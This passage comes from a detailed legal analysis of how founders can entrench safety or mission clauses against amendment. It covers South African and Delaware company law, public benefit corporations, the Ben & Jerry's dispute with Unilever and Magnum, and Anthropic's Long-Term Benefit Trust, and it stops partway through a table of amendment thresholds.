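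A prohibition on amendment probably doesn't stop a court from ordering one, even though paragraph (c) makes no exception for courts. Section 15(2)(d) prevents a memorandum from altering the effect of an "unalterable provision", which LawLibrary's *Companies Act, 2008* (2009), the Act as first published, defines as one that does not expressly let the memorandum change its effect. Section 16 expressly lets the memorandum vary who may propose an amendment, but not whether a court may order one. If a prohibition did bind courts, a controlling shareholder could write an abusive rule, prohibit its amendment and put it beyond any remedy.

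The holders of the 990 votes would still need a reason that a court would accept. They bought shares in a company with "(RF)" in its name, so they would find it hard to argue that the safety clause was unfair. They would have a better case if the clause had become impossible to obey or threatened to close the company.

The prohibition is also easy to create, because an existing company can insert new provisions by special resolution. A 75% majority might therefore be able to adopt a rule that even a unanimous vote cannot remove. Members who voted against it would have to rely on the same court remedy.

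#### Forgiving a breach instead of amending the clause

In South Africa, a majority can undermine a locked clause without amending it. Under section 20(2), shareholders can ratify, by special resolution, an act of the company or its directors that went beyond a limit in the memorandum. Suppose clause 4 bars the company from releasing an AI model until it has published a safety policy. The directors release one without a policy, and the majority ratifies the release with its 990 votes. This could happen every year. The ten-vote member could ask the High Court to stop a release in advance, but would have few grounds for complaint after a ratification.

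Locke proposes excluding ratification in the memorandum itself. The Act contains an anti-avoidance rule, but Locke argues that the exclusion is not an attempt to escape section 20, because it only places a greater restriction on the company than would otherwise apply. Section 15(2)(a)(iii) allows such restrictions. A founder who wants the safety policy to last should therefore lock the duty, the prohibition and the exclusion of ratification together.

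#### Changes since 2011

Parliament has amended the Act several times without weakening the prohibition. During work on the 2011 amending Act, the South African Government published committee amendments that kept paragraph (c) and added paragraph (d), which supports the courts' power with a rule on unalterable provisions.

Since 27 December 2024, under the Companies Amendment Act 16 of 2024, an amendment normally takes effect ten business days after CIPC receives the company's notice, unless CIPC endorses or rejects it sooner. Previously, it took effect when the company filed the notice, or on a later date stated in the notice. If the holders of the 990 votes filed an invalid deletion of clause 4, the objecting member would have about two weeks to seek an urgent court order, provided it knew about the filing. Parliament of South Africa's *Companies Amendment Bill* (2023), which led to Act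 16, also covered matters such as contested company names and unpaid rent during business rescue. A second amending Act in 2024 dealt with time limits for proceedings against directors.

### The result in each country

The outcome for the 990 votes depends on whether the founders chose an outright ban or required the ten-vote member's consent. The South African row is based on the assumption that the ban covers itself.

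| Country | What it takes to add a lock after formation | Can 990 of 1,000 votes delete a clause that "may not be amended"? | Can they delete it if the ten-vote member must consent? | Who can remove the strongest lock? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Special resolution | Probably | No | The members, with the required consent, or a court |
| India | All members in a private company, special resolution in a public one | Probably | No | The members, with the required consent, or the company law tribunal |
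| Singapore | Agreement of all members | No | No | All the members |
| Netherlands | More than half the votes cast, unless the articles require more | No | No | A unanimous vote with all the capital represented; a court can refuse to apply the lock |
| South Africa | Special resolution | No | No | Probably only a court |

Small shareholders have most reason to worry about the Dutch rule in the second column, because it lets a bare majority entrench a provision. Dutch courts can annul a resolution that is unreasonable or unfair, which gives the minority some protection.

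### Keeping the clause but leaving the company

In each of the five countries, as in Britain, whoever holds the 990 votes may find it easier to sell the business to a new company than to delete the clause. The law sometimes gives shareholders a vote on such a sale, but does not require a very large majority. Chambers' *Shareholders Rights and Shareholder Activism 2025* (2025) notes that an NV's shareholders must approve board decisions that make an important change to the company's identity or character, in principle by a simple majority. South Africa requires a special resolution to sell the greater part of a company's assets, and the 990 votes are enough to pass either vote.

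A South African company can also merge into another one. Under the 2008 Act, a merger can dissolve the old companies and move everything they own to a new one with its own memorandum. Again, a special resolution is enough. A dissenting shareholder can ask for the court's permission to challenge the merger, but has to show something like manifest unfairness to a class of shareholders, a conflict of interest or a serious breach of procedure. The loss of a safety policy doesn't obviously count as any of these. Section 15(2)(a)(iii) allows the founders to set a stricter condition in the memorandum by requiring the guardian's consent to a sale or merger, and the court could act on a breach of that condition.

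Buying out the last objector is a more effective way to remove an entrenched provision in some countries than in others. Singapore's 2026 changes adjusted how a bidder calculates the squeeze-out threshold. Once a Singapore bidder owns every share, it is "all the members" and can remove clause 5. A Dutch owner with 95% of the capital can ask a court to order a buy-out and then hold a meeting at which it represents all the capital. But the court must refuse if a remaining shareholder holds a share with special control rights under the articles, so a Dutch guardian should hold such a share. In South Africa, a bidder who acquired every share would still face the prohibition on amendment, and would have to either persuade a court to lift it or merge the company out of existence.

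## Delaware charters and public benefit corporations

Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware companies, as are more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, according to *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy* (Chen and Mezzanotti, 2026). In Delaware, a company's articles are called its charter, or certificate of incorporation, and its members are called stockholders. Under the state's General Corporation Law, stockholders cannot change the charter unless the directors agree, which protects a founding mission better than UK law does. However, a merger can remove a clause that the charter appears to lock, and in this respect the protection is weaker than in the UK.

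### The directors' veto

Section 242, in the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*, sets the rules for changing a charter. The directors must first pass a resolution that sets out the amendment and declares it advisable. The stockholders must then approve it, normally by a majority of all outstanding shares entitled to vote. In a company with 1,000 voting shares, that means 501 votes, however many stockholders take part. A British company would need 750 if everyone voted.

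In Britain, members with 5% of the votes can make the directors call a meeting to vote on a special resolution. Delaware stockholders cannot start a charter amendment or force one on an unwilling board, according to Open Casebook's teaching text *DGCL Sec. 242*. The directors can also reserve the right to abandon an amendment after the stockholders have approved it.

In Delaware, an investor with 90% of the shares cannot delete a safety clause from the charter unless the directors propose the deletion. But that investor can normally vote in new directors who will. The board's veto therefore protects a mission only if someone other than the investors chooses the board. Anthropic's arrangement, in which trustees elect a majority of the directors, depends on this. The veto also covers mergers and moves to another state, because they too start with a board resolution.

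The directors themselves may want to drop the mission. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that Anthropic and OpenAI have guarded against the wrong people by limiting their stockholders' power. Both companies depend on scarce staff, whom they pay partly in equity, and on large technology companies that supply money and computing power. These groups also gain from higher profits, and a board that has nothing to fear from a stockholder vote may still give in to them.

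### Higher votes and class votes

Section 102(b)(4) of the Delaware Code allows a charter to require more than a bare majority vote of the stockholders or the directors for any corporate action. Under Section 242(b)(4), the company can alter or repeal that requirement only by the same larger vote.

If a developer's Delaware charter requires 85% of the votes to delete its safety clause, an investor with 60% cannot get around this by deleting the 85% rule first. Delaware law protects the rule even if the drafter forgot to, whereas a British drafter has to make the rule cover itself. Once the directors have proposed it, a simple majority of the votes is enough to add an 85% rule to an existing charter, so a narrow majority can create a rule that it cannot later remove. An outright ban on amendment would probably fail, since section 242 lets a company amend its charter "in any and as many respects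 as may be desired".

Section 242(b)(2) gives a class of stock a separate vote on any charter amendment that would adversely change its powers, preferences or special rights. A majority of the class's outstanding shares must approve the amendment, even if the charter gives the class no votes. If the amendment harms only one series within a class, that series votes as a separate class. A guardian that holds the only share in its class can therefore block an amendment that would take away its rights, as it could in Britain.

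A class also votes separately on changes to the number of its authorised shares, the maximum that the company may issue, unless the charter leaves that decision to the stockholders as a whole. The maximum matters to anyone relying on a percentage stake, because a company that has reached it must raise it before issuing shares that would dilute them. Under section 242(d), a company listed on a national stock exchange can generally raise it if more votes are cast for than against, unless its charter expressly requires otherwise.

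In the Delaware case *Salama v. Simon*, a charter said that a majority of all outstanding voting power could increase the number of authorised shares. A stockholder argued that this set a higher standard than section 242(d), and the company disagreed. *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code*, approved in June 2026, adopts the company's reading for common clauses of this type. Since 1 August 2026, a clause that lets a majority of the stock change the number of authorised shares without a separate class vote does not displace the easier rule in section 242(d) unless it expressly opts out or requires a larger vote. A developer that plans to list its shares and relies on a voting percentage to protect its mission should write the opt-out into its charter.

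### Removing a protected clause by merger

The developer with the 85% rule could set up an empty subsidiary whose charter has no safety clause, then merge into it. By default, the merger needs a board resolution and the approval of a majority of the outstanding shares. The old company and its charter would disappear without a vote to amend the charter.

Under the doctrine of independent legal significance, Delaware courts generally treat a step as valid if one section of the corporation law authorises it, even if another section would have blocked the same result. In *Gunderson v. The Trade Desk, Inc* (2024), the Delaware Court of Chancery illustrated the doctrine with two old cases about preferred stock, which ranks ahead of ordinary ("common") stock for payment. In 1936 the state's Supreme Court struck down a charter amendment that cancelled unpaid preferred dividends. Four years later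 it let a company cancel such dividends through a merger.

The leading modern case is *Warner v Chris-Craft* (1989). Time had bought about half of Warner's common stock and planned to complete the takeover by merging a subsidiary into Warner. The merger would convert Warner's Series B preferred stock into a new Time preferred stock, which both sides accepted would hurt the holders. Warner could not "amend, alter or repeal" its charter to their disadvantage without the consent of two-thirds of the series. The court held that the holders had no vote on the merger, because the charter protected them only against amendments, and the harm came from the conversion of their shares, which the merger rules allowed.

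The preferred stockholders in the Delaware Supreme Court's *Elliott Associates, LP v. Avatex Corp* (1998) had a better clause, which required the consent of two-thirds of them for any harmful "amendment, alteration or repeal, whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise". Avatex was in poor financial shape. On 13 April 1998 it created a subsidiary called Xetava, and the next day it announced that it would merge into Xetava, which would then rename itself Avatex. The preferred stockholders would lose their priority and receive about 73% of the new common stock, although they said that all of Avatex's value already belonged to them.

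Those last words decided the case. Avatex argued that the clause covered only a merger that Avatex survived with an amended charter. The court reasoned that every merging company ceases to exist in a consolidation, so the drafters must have meant to cover deals that eliminated the charter. The merger would make the old charter a "legal nullity", which amounted to a repeal, so the preferred stockholders could vote on it.

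The court did not overrule *Warner*, and it explained to drafters how different wordings would be read. If a clause mentions only amendment, alteration or repeal, the stockholders it protects get no vote on a merger. If it adds the *Avatex* words, they can vote on a merger that harms them by removing their protections. A clause can also give them a vote on every merger.

Courts have read charter voting requirements strictly. In a 1992 case, a court found the words "by amendment" followed by "or otherwise" too vague to cover a merger. In 1999, UPS put a new parent company with a different charter over the existing company, whose charter required a larger vote for "any amendments to or deletion of" one article. The judge held that this requirement did not apply, partly because the existing company kept its charter unchanged as a subsidiary.

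In 2024, The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, wanted to become a Nevada corporation. Its charter required two-thirds of the voting power to "amend or repeal" certain articles, and the Nevada charter would be inconsistent with some of them. Jeff Green, the chief executive, controlled about 49% of the votes. He would have needed roughly a third of the remaining votes to reach two-thirds, but only about one in fifty to reach a simple majority. The Delaware Court of Chancery held that a simple majority was enough, because the company was converting under section 266 and its two-thirds rule covered only amendments under section 242.

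Conversion became an easy route only in 2022. Until then, section 266 required the consent of every stockholder, including those without votes. When the legislature lowered the requirement to a majority, it protected older companies by treating any clause that restricts mergers as if it also restricted conversions. That rule covers only companies incorporated before 1 August 2022, and it did not help the stockholder who sued The Trade Desk, because the two-thirds clause did not mention mergers either.

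He argued that the court should look at what the deal did rather than at its legal form. This argument has some force, since an investor who reads that repealing a clause takes a two-thirds vote would hardly expect a bare majority to be able to replace the whole charter. The judge answered that companies and investors need predictable rules, and that drafters have had the right wording available for decades. That answer is fair to a founder with a good lawyer, but it doesn't help one who copied an old charter.

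In Britain, a scheme of arrangement cannot override a separate class of shareholders that votes against it, but Delaware law does not automatically give a class its own vote on a merger. A Delaware charter that gives a guardian a special share should therefore require the guardian's consent to any amendment, merger, consolidation, conversion, move to another state or sale of the main business that would remove the protected clause or leave the business no longer bound by it.

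### What a public benefit corporation must do

Delaware created the public benefit corporation in 2013 as a for-profit company with a duty beyond making money for its stockholders. Anthropic took this form when it was founded in 2021. OpenAI's business adopted it in October 2025 after negotiations with state attorneys general. Delaware's attorney general said the new structure "requires primacy for safety and security" (Delaware News (2025)).

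The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires the charter to name at least one specific public benefit. The directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated benefit. The law does not specify how much weight each should carry. The company must report to its stockholders on its progress at least every two years, but need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it.

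Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares. Chen and Mezzanotti put Anthropic's value at $965 billion in June 2026, so 2% would be worth about $19 billion. In a listed company, the threshold is 2% or $2 million in shares, whichever is less. Going public therefore makes a mission much easier to enforce in court, although it also brings in stockholders who may care less about the mission.

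People harmed by the company's products cannot enforce the duty to balance interests, because under Section 365 the directors owe them no duty on account of their interest in the public benefit. The section also protects directors against stockholders if their decision was informed and disinterested, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". By default, directors without a conflict of interest who fail to balance the interests have not acted in bad faith or disloyally. A charter can therefore excuse them from paying damages, which Delaware law allows for carelessness but not for bad faith or disloyalty. Founders who want a stronger duty can write in the charter that such a failure counts as bad faith or disloyalty.

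In July 2026, a court issued the first written ruling on how these duties apply to a change of control. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) describes the case, *Drakes Landing v Tilden Park*. MPower Financing, a student loan company, was short of cash in early 2025 and accepted a rescue from two existing lenders that could raise their share of its common stock from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued, saying that the independent directors who approved the deal should have got a better price.

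Directors of an ordinary Delaware company who sell control must seek the highest value reasonably available for the stockholders. The judge held that this rule does not bind directors of a public benefit corporation, because it conflicts with their duty to balance competing interests. He dismissed the claim under section 365 because the stockholders accepted that the directors were independent and complained only about the search for a better offer. He did not decide whether a court in another case could review whether directors had balanced the interests reasonably.

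The ruling helps directors who want to turn down the highest bidder because that bidder would abandon a safety policy. Directors who accept the bid can rely on the same protection, provided they considered the public benefit and had nothing personal to gain. A 2025 law also makes deals harder for stockholders to challenge, because it widened the protection for those approved by disinterested directors or stockholders in any Delaware company. The judge said he would almost certainly have dismissed the MPower claim under that law too.

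Goldblatt argues in *The Inverted Benefit Corporation* that the public benefit corporation suits OpenAI badly. The legislature wrote the statute for businesses that wanted to add a social purpose, and it shields directors who give up some profit for that purpose. OpenAI started with a mission and adopted the form to make room for profit, so the shield now protects directors who give up some of the mission. The text of section 365 supports him because it protects an informed, disinterested decision whichever interest loses.

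### Giving up the status

A company stops being a public benefit corporation by amending its charter. The directors must propose the amendment, and until 2020 holders of two-thirds of the outstanding voting shares had to approve it. The legislature then repealed that rule, so a majority is now enough unless the charter requires more. In a company with 1,000 voting shares, blocking the change used to take 334 shares and now takes 500.

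The same reform made it easier to become a public benefit corporation. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the reform cut the required vote to a simple majority, and that the first two major public companies to convert, Veeva Systems and United Therapeutics, decided to do so in 2020 and 2021. Boards may be more willing to try a form they can leave, but the legislature could have made it easier to join without making it easier to leave. The legislature kept one absolute rule, which bars a nonprofit corporation without stock from merging with a public benefit corporation.

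Few companies have used their charters to restore the higher vote. *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024) found that only four of the 19 listed public benefit corporations it studied required a larger majority to end the status or change the stated benefit. At the other 15, the mission had no more protection against amendment than other charter terms.

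Nobody appears to have published a count of the companies that have given up public benefit status. Chen and Mezzanotti count more than 6,000 public benefit corporations registered in Delaware by the end of 2024, about 1% of the corporations formed there since 2013. New registrations rose until 2020 and then fell modestly. Within three years of founding, 11.2% of these companies had raised venture capital, compared with 5.6% of other start-ups. Chen and Mezzanotti attribute the difference mainly to investors with social goals. Investors without such goals may see little reason to avoid these companies, since investors with a majority can usually end the status if they also control the board.

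The best-known company to give up benefit corporation status is xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, although it did so under Nevada law. Musk founded it in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, which had to have an outsider assess its social impact every year and publish a report, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. State records show that it gave up the status in May 2024, while Musk was in litigation with OpenAI (MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*), but the press did not report this until 2025. In May 2025, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman cited xAI as one of the AI developers that used the form when he defended his own company's move to it. By the spring of 2026, SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, had absorbed xAI (Malay Mail's *Musk grilled on AI profits at OpenAI trial* (2026)).

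## Ben and Jerry's: a protected mission under pressure

Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream maker in Vermont, has had a board with the power to protect its social mission since Unilever bought the company in 2000. For two decades the board and its owner settled their differences in private. The board has since sued the owner twice, and by the end of January 2026 every independent director was gone.

### The 2000 sale

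Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in 1978 and took it public in 1984. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) recounts that by 1999 the company's shares had lost almost half their peak value, which attracted buyers. Unilever, a consumer goods group, bought the company for $43.60 a share. Cohen's holding was worth about $39 million and Greenfield's about $9.6 million (*$326 million persuades Ben & Jerry's to sell out*, The Seattle Times, 2000).

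To win the deal, Unilever agreed to a board that it would not control. The merger agreement, which Cohen later filed in full with a court as an exhibit to his *Declaration of Ben Cohen* (2022), gave Unilever two of the 11 seats, one of them for the chief executive. Seven went to independent "Class I" directors and two to nominees of an outside company, Meadowbrook Lane. According to Fried and Reiter, the articles filed later reserved all nine of those seats for Class I directors. Each class nominates its own successors every year, and Unilever must elect them. Unilever may remove an independent director only if a majority of that class asks it to in writing.

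The board received "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. It could stop the chief executive from launching a product, changing a recipe, approving an advertisement or licensing the trademark if a majority reasonably judged that this would damage the brand. Unilever kept control of finance and operations and had the final say on the annual business plan. It also chose the chief executive, after consulting some of the directors in good faith. The company had to give at least $1.1 million a year to charity for ten years, and to continue afterwards as long as the work of the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a separate charity, remained "reasonably acceptable to Unilever".

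### Which documents held the protection

| Document | What it protected | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Merger agreement, a contract under New York law | The board's powers, the choice and removal of directors, and the charitable payments | Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's subsidiary Conopco; individual directors, for the rules on appointing and removing them |
| Shareholders' agreement | The same board powers, with a statement that the board had no others | Its parties; Unilever was the only shareholder |
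| Articles of incorporation | The mission statement and the rules for choosing independent directors | Normally the shareholders, which again meant Unilever |

Under the merger agreement, two people close to the company, Henry Morgan and Jeffrey Furman, could together enforce the promises to keep jobs and operations in Vermont. Anyone who was a director just before an alleged breach could enforce the ban on removing directors. But the agreement names nobody to enforce the clauses on the mission and the brand. Unilever made those promises to Ben & Jerry's itself, a company it owned outright and whose chief executive it chose. Unless the board could sue in the company's name, nobody independent of Unilever could enforce them.

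The amendment clause has a similar weakness. On the company's side, a majority of the directors who were in office in April 2000 and still serve must approve any change to the agreement. The clause provides for delegates of those directors, but does not cover what happens once the last of them has left.

### The Israeli licence

Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had held the licence to make and sell the ice cream in Israel since the late 1980s, and he also sold it in Israeli settlements in the occupied West Bank. In July 2020 the board resolved to end sales in the settlements. On 19 July 2021, over Unilever's objections, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022.

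The chief executive added a sentence saying that the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board had not agreed to this and told NBC so. Fried and Reiter argue that the board's plan could only have meant leaving Israel altogether, because Israeli law forbids a company to refuse sales in one place while selling in another.

More than 30 American states had laws against investing in or doing business with companies that boycott Israel. New York's pension fund sold $111 million of Unilever shares, and Florida, Texas, Illinois, Arizona and others also divested. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, puts the total divested at almost $1 billion and reports that Unilever's shares fell 8% in the first week and more than a fifth over six months, cutting the company's value by $20 billion to $26 billion.

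Zinger sued, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him the Hebrew brand names, the right to register Arabic ones, and everything else he needed to sell the ice cream in Israel and the West Bank indefinitely. The board sued Unilever on 5 July, arguing that the transfer needed its consent. One clause let the board veto licensing decisions "by the CEO", but Unilever had made this deal itself. Another clause, however, said Unilever could not stop Ben & Jerry's from meeting its obligations on the mission and the brand. The two sides settled in December 2022, so no court decided whether the transfer needed the board's consent.

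Under the settlement, Unilever promised to respect the board's authority. It also promised to pay $5 million to human rights groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. Unilever later agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on almonds from Palestinian farmers.

### The chief executive and the chair

The peace lasted less than two years, and the independent directors sued again in November 2024. Their fullest account is in a brief they filed jointly with the foundation, Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026). Its allegations have not been tested at trial. The directors say that in December 2023 Unilever blocked a call for a permanent ceasefire in Gaza and threatened to dismantle the board and sue its members if they published it. They also say that Unilever blocked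 three more statements on Gaza within six months, while taking public positions on other conflicts, and that in January 2025 it stopped an Inauguration Day post because it named Donald Trump.

Unilever also refused to fund the groups Mittal had chosen. Fried and Reiter note that in March 2024 an arbitrator found the first of these refusals reasonable.

David Stever, the chief executive, had started at the company as a tour guide more than 30 years earlier. The directors allege that Peter ter Kulve, who ran Unilever's ice cream business, told Stever in February 2024, "I will get rid of them or fire you if they don't change." They say Unilever told the board on 3 March 2025 that it planned to replace Stever and gave it four days to respond. Unilever denies censoring the company and says Stever resigned voluntarily, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing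 Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). Even if the directors are right, the merger agreement entitled them only to consultation, so Unilever could hear their objections and still dismiss Stever. Greenfield left the company in September 2025, and Gioino links his departure to Stever's removal.

Unilever next audited the foundation, for the first time in 24 years, and stopped its funding in June 2025, saying that the trustees had resisted basic oversight. The directors reply that the audit found no wrongdoing and that Unilever never gave them the report. They also say that Unilever offered Mittal a prominent post at a charity it would fund, on condition that she resign and the board drop its lawsuit, and threatened to publicise allegations against her if she refused. The foundation disputes those allegations in its *Refutation of Allegations Against A Mittal and Foundation* (2026).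 In March 2026 Mittal sued Unilever for defamation, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Former Ben & Jerry's Chair Sues Unilever for Defamation* (2026).

### The spin-off and the August 2026 ruling

Unilever announced in March 2024 that it would separate its ice cream brands from the rest of the group. The new owner of Ben & Jerry's, The Magnum Ice Cream Company, became independent on 6 December 2025, and Unilever kept a stake of just under 20%. The directors say that Magnum had assured investors that the governance of Ben & Jerry's would not change.

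Within ten days, Magnum had amended the by-laws, the company's lower-ranking internal rules. A nine-year term limit, applied retroactively, disqualified Mittal and two other directors. The other independent directors resigned rather than sign a new code of conduct. By late January 2026 only two of the eight directors remained, both linked to the parent company and Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

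Magnum did this without amending the clause that forbids the owner to remove independent directors. It maintains that the changes are "wholly aligned with the merger agreement" (quoted in Marrow, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*). The new code has some basis in the agreement, which already required directors to follow Unilever's code of conduct. The term limit is much harder to defend. A ban on removing directors gives very little protection if the owner can write a rule that makes the current ones ineligible. A special share whose holder had to consent to any change in the by-laws would have helped.

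On 21 August 2026 Judge P. Kevin Castel dismissed seven claims and part of an eighth. He held that the merger agreement listed the independent directors' powers exhaustively and that "they do not include the right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's", according to DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026). He therefore dismissed the claims about blocked political statements without deciding whether Unilever had broken its promises. The former directors may still challenge the new eligibility rules, and the claims concerning $2.5 million for human rights groups and the payments for almonds also survive. Magnum replaced Unilever as the main defendant.

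The results so far closely match the enforcement rights in the merger agreement. The claims over the mission failed, and the agreement had named nobody to enforce it. The dispute over the ban on removal, which individual directors had a right to enforce, continues.

Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new directors for the independent board and signalled that it would replace the foundation. Cohen told Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, that the company had appointed the directors improperly. A company spokesperson responded that the appointments gave it the governance the merger agreement required. If the former directors win, a court will have to decide who belongs on the board.

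### Do guardians do more harm than good?

Fried and Reiter, of Harvard University, use the case to argue against "investor-overriding guardians", their term for people who choose their own successors and can sacrifice profit for a mission whatever the investors want. They think such guardians can do too much as well as too little. The second is the usual criticism, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* makes it of AI developers. Nobody can dismiss the guardians or write an incentive scheme for a goal as open-ended as benefiting society, so they may cause "double trouble" by both harming investors and setting back their own mission.

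On this view, the Ben & Jerry's board cost Unilever billions of dollars and turned a licence that was about to expire into a permanent right to sell. Fried and Reiter find the same pattern at OpenAI, whose nonprofit board dismissed its chief executive in 2023 and had to take him back within days. They see less danger at Anthropic, because a large majority of its investors can remove the guardians. They predict that few companies will choose guardians that investors cannot remove.

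The argument identifies a real danger, but the evidence for it is thin. By the paper's count, only three companies have ever had such guardians, and only two of those had guardians investors could not remove. Fried has also served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper discusses.

The count is small partly because it includes only companies whose mission conflicted sharply with investors' interests from the start. It excludes Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug maker controlled by a foundation, on the grounds that the foundation's aims are closely aligned with investors' interests. It also excludes Bosch, the German engineering company, because it has no outside investors of the relevant kind. These exclusions are reasonable, but they leave out companies in which self-appointed guardians and a profitable business have lasted for decades. The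 Novo Nordisk Foundation also owns a large stake in the company, so it bears part of the cost of its decisions, which the Ben & Jerry's directors did not. The Reuters trustees, who could outvote investors from 1984, are a closer comparison because they had no such stake. They caused no similar collapse, though partly because they gave way to Thomson.

The fall in Unilever's value also had other causes. Unilever published disappointing results in the same week as the announcement about Israel, and Fried and Reiter cite a report that attributed a 6% drop to rising commodity prices. The six-month period ended in January 2022, when Unilever's failed bid for the consumer health business of the drug maker GSK became public and its shares fell again. A report they cite on the chief executive's retirement mentions that bid and the arrival of an activist investor. The states' divestments came to less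 than 1% of a company worth about $150 billion, so the sales alone could hardly explain a fall of a fifth. Investors did sue over Unilever's statements about the boycott, but Legal Newsline's *Parent company of Ben & Jerry's defeats class action over Israel boycott* reports that the judge dismissed the case because the investors had not shown that executives knew their statements were inaccurate. The boycott clearly did some damage, but the ruling did not settle how much, and nobody has separated its effect from the other causes.

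It is also disputable whether the board betrayed its mission. Fried and Reiter point out that the mission statement is "nonpartisan" and that the company's historical priorities were things like sustainable farming. But the version attached to the merger agreement also refers to injustice in "international communities" and to "nonviolent ways to achieve peace and justice", and the agreement allows the mission to evolve. Judging the board only on the Israeli licence also leaves out the rest of its first two decades. The directors say they prevented the closure of a factory in Vermont and resisted cheaper ingredients, and that the foundation received more than $68 million from Unilever over 24 years.

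The licence dispute still went badly for the board, partly because its powers were too weak to enforce its decision. Unilever controlled the chief executive, the website and the money, and it could sell the Israeli rights before any court ruled on the board's objection. Fried and Reiter describe these directors as fully insulated from investors, yet Magnum removed them within weeks of taking over. Fried and Reiter reply that the legality of the removal is still in dispute, and that for more than four years everyone, including Unilever, had acted as if the directors could not be removed.

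## Anthropic and its Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust that can elect most of its board and whose members have no financial interest in the company. This gives the trust a stronger position as guardian than the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's had.

That trust now has to work alongside public investors. Anthropic's shares have traded on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026 under the symbol ANT. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Rao's *Statement of Changes in Beneficial Ownership* (2026) shows that the chief financial officer sold shares eight days after trading began at about $90 to $92 each, compared with the offer price of $83.

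### How the trust works

Under its charter, Anthropic's public benefit is "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity". Delaware law lets the directors decide how much weight to give that benefit, so its influence on the company's decisions depends largely on who they are.

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 and issued it a special class of stock, Class T, which carries the right to elect some of the directors and few other rights. Morley, Berger and Simmerman described the arrangement that year in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. They had designed it as Anthropic's outside lawyers, so they knew the documents well but had little reason to dwell on the faults.

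The trust is designed to have five voting trustees. Unlike most trusts, it has no named beneficiaries, because it is a "purpose trust" under Delaware law. The trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic pursues both profit and its mission. A trustee who focused on safety and ignored the company's finances would arguably be neglecting part of the job.

Anthropic chose the original trustees, and since then the trustees have chosen their own successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Trustees serve one-year terms so that the others can regularly reconsider each appointment. This keeps trustees accountable to one another, but it also lets a majority drop a dissenting colleague within a year.

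The trustees can ask Anthropic for any information or resources they reasonably need. The company can refuse, for example to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid a clearly unreasonable expense.

A purpose trust has no beneficiaries to sue negligent trustees, so someone else needs the right to do so. The trust agreement gives that right to Anthropic and to groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough, but not to safety organisations or the public.

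### From one director to a majority

Under the original plan, the trust would elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. The charter set the last stage for 24 May 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever was earlier. The fundraising date came first, and the trust gained the right to elect three directors in November 2024.

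The trust was slow to use its rights. It was due to elect its first director in September 2023, but Anthropic did not announce one until May 2024, when it named the technology executive Jay Kreps. Directors appointed by the trust became a majority of the board only in April 2026, about 17 months after the trust gained the power to choose a majority. Kingston, a business ethics teacher who tracked the appointments on a forum, quotes the company's statement that the arrival of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, created the majority.

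Kreps left the following month. By Kingston's count, the board then had six directors, only three of whom the trust had chosen. A tied board vote fails, so three of the six directors can block a proposal but cannot pass one.

The trust also had vacancies. Two of the original trustees left, in December 2023 and April 2024, and by mid-2026 Kingston could identify only three trustees: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health; Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist; and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. Kingston thought they covered foreign policy and economic disruption well but were weaker on the danger of humans losing control of AI systems.

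### The amendment rules before the company listed

Morley and colleagues describe three ways to make a change that could materially alter the trust or its rights:

- The trustees and the stockholders could agree to it.
- The trustees and the directors could agree to it, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
- A large enough majority of the stockholders could make it without the trustees' consent.

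Anthropic called the last of these a "failsafe". The majority it needed would grow over time, but neither the company nor its lawyers said at first how large it had to be.

The figures came out in 2024, when Zach Stein-Perlman obtained Anthropic's charter from the State of Delaware. He published the relevant terms in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* on AI Lab Watch, his website monitoring AI companies. The charter called the required vote the "Transfer Approval Threshold", and stockholders could reach it in either of two ways.

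| | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
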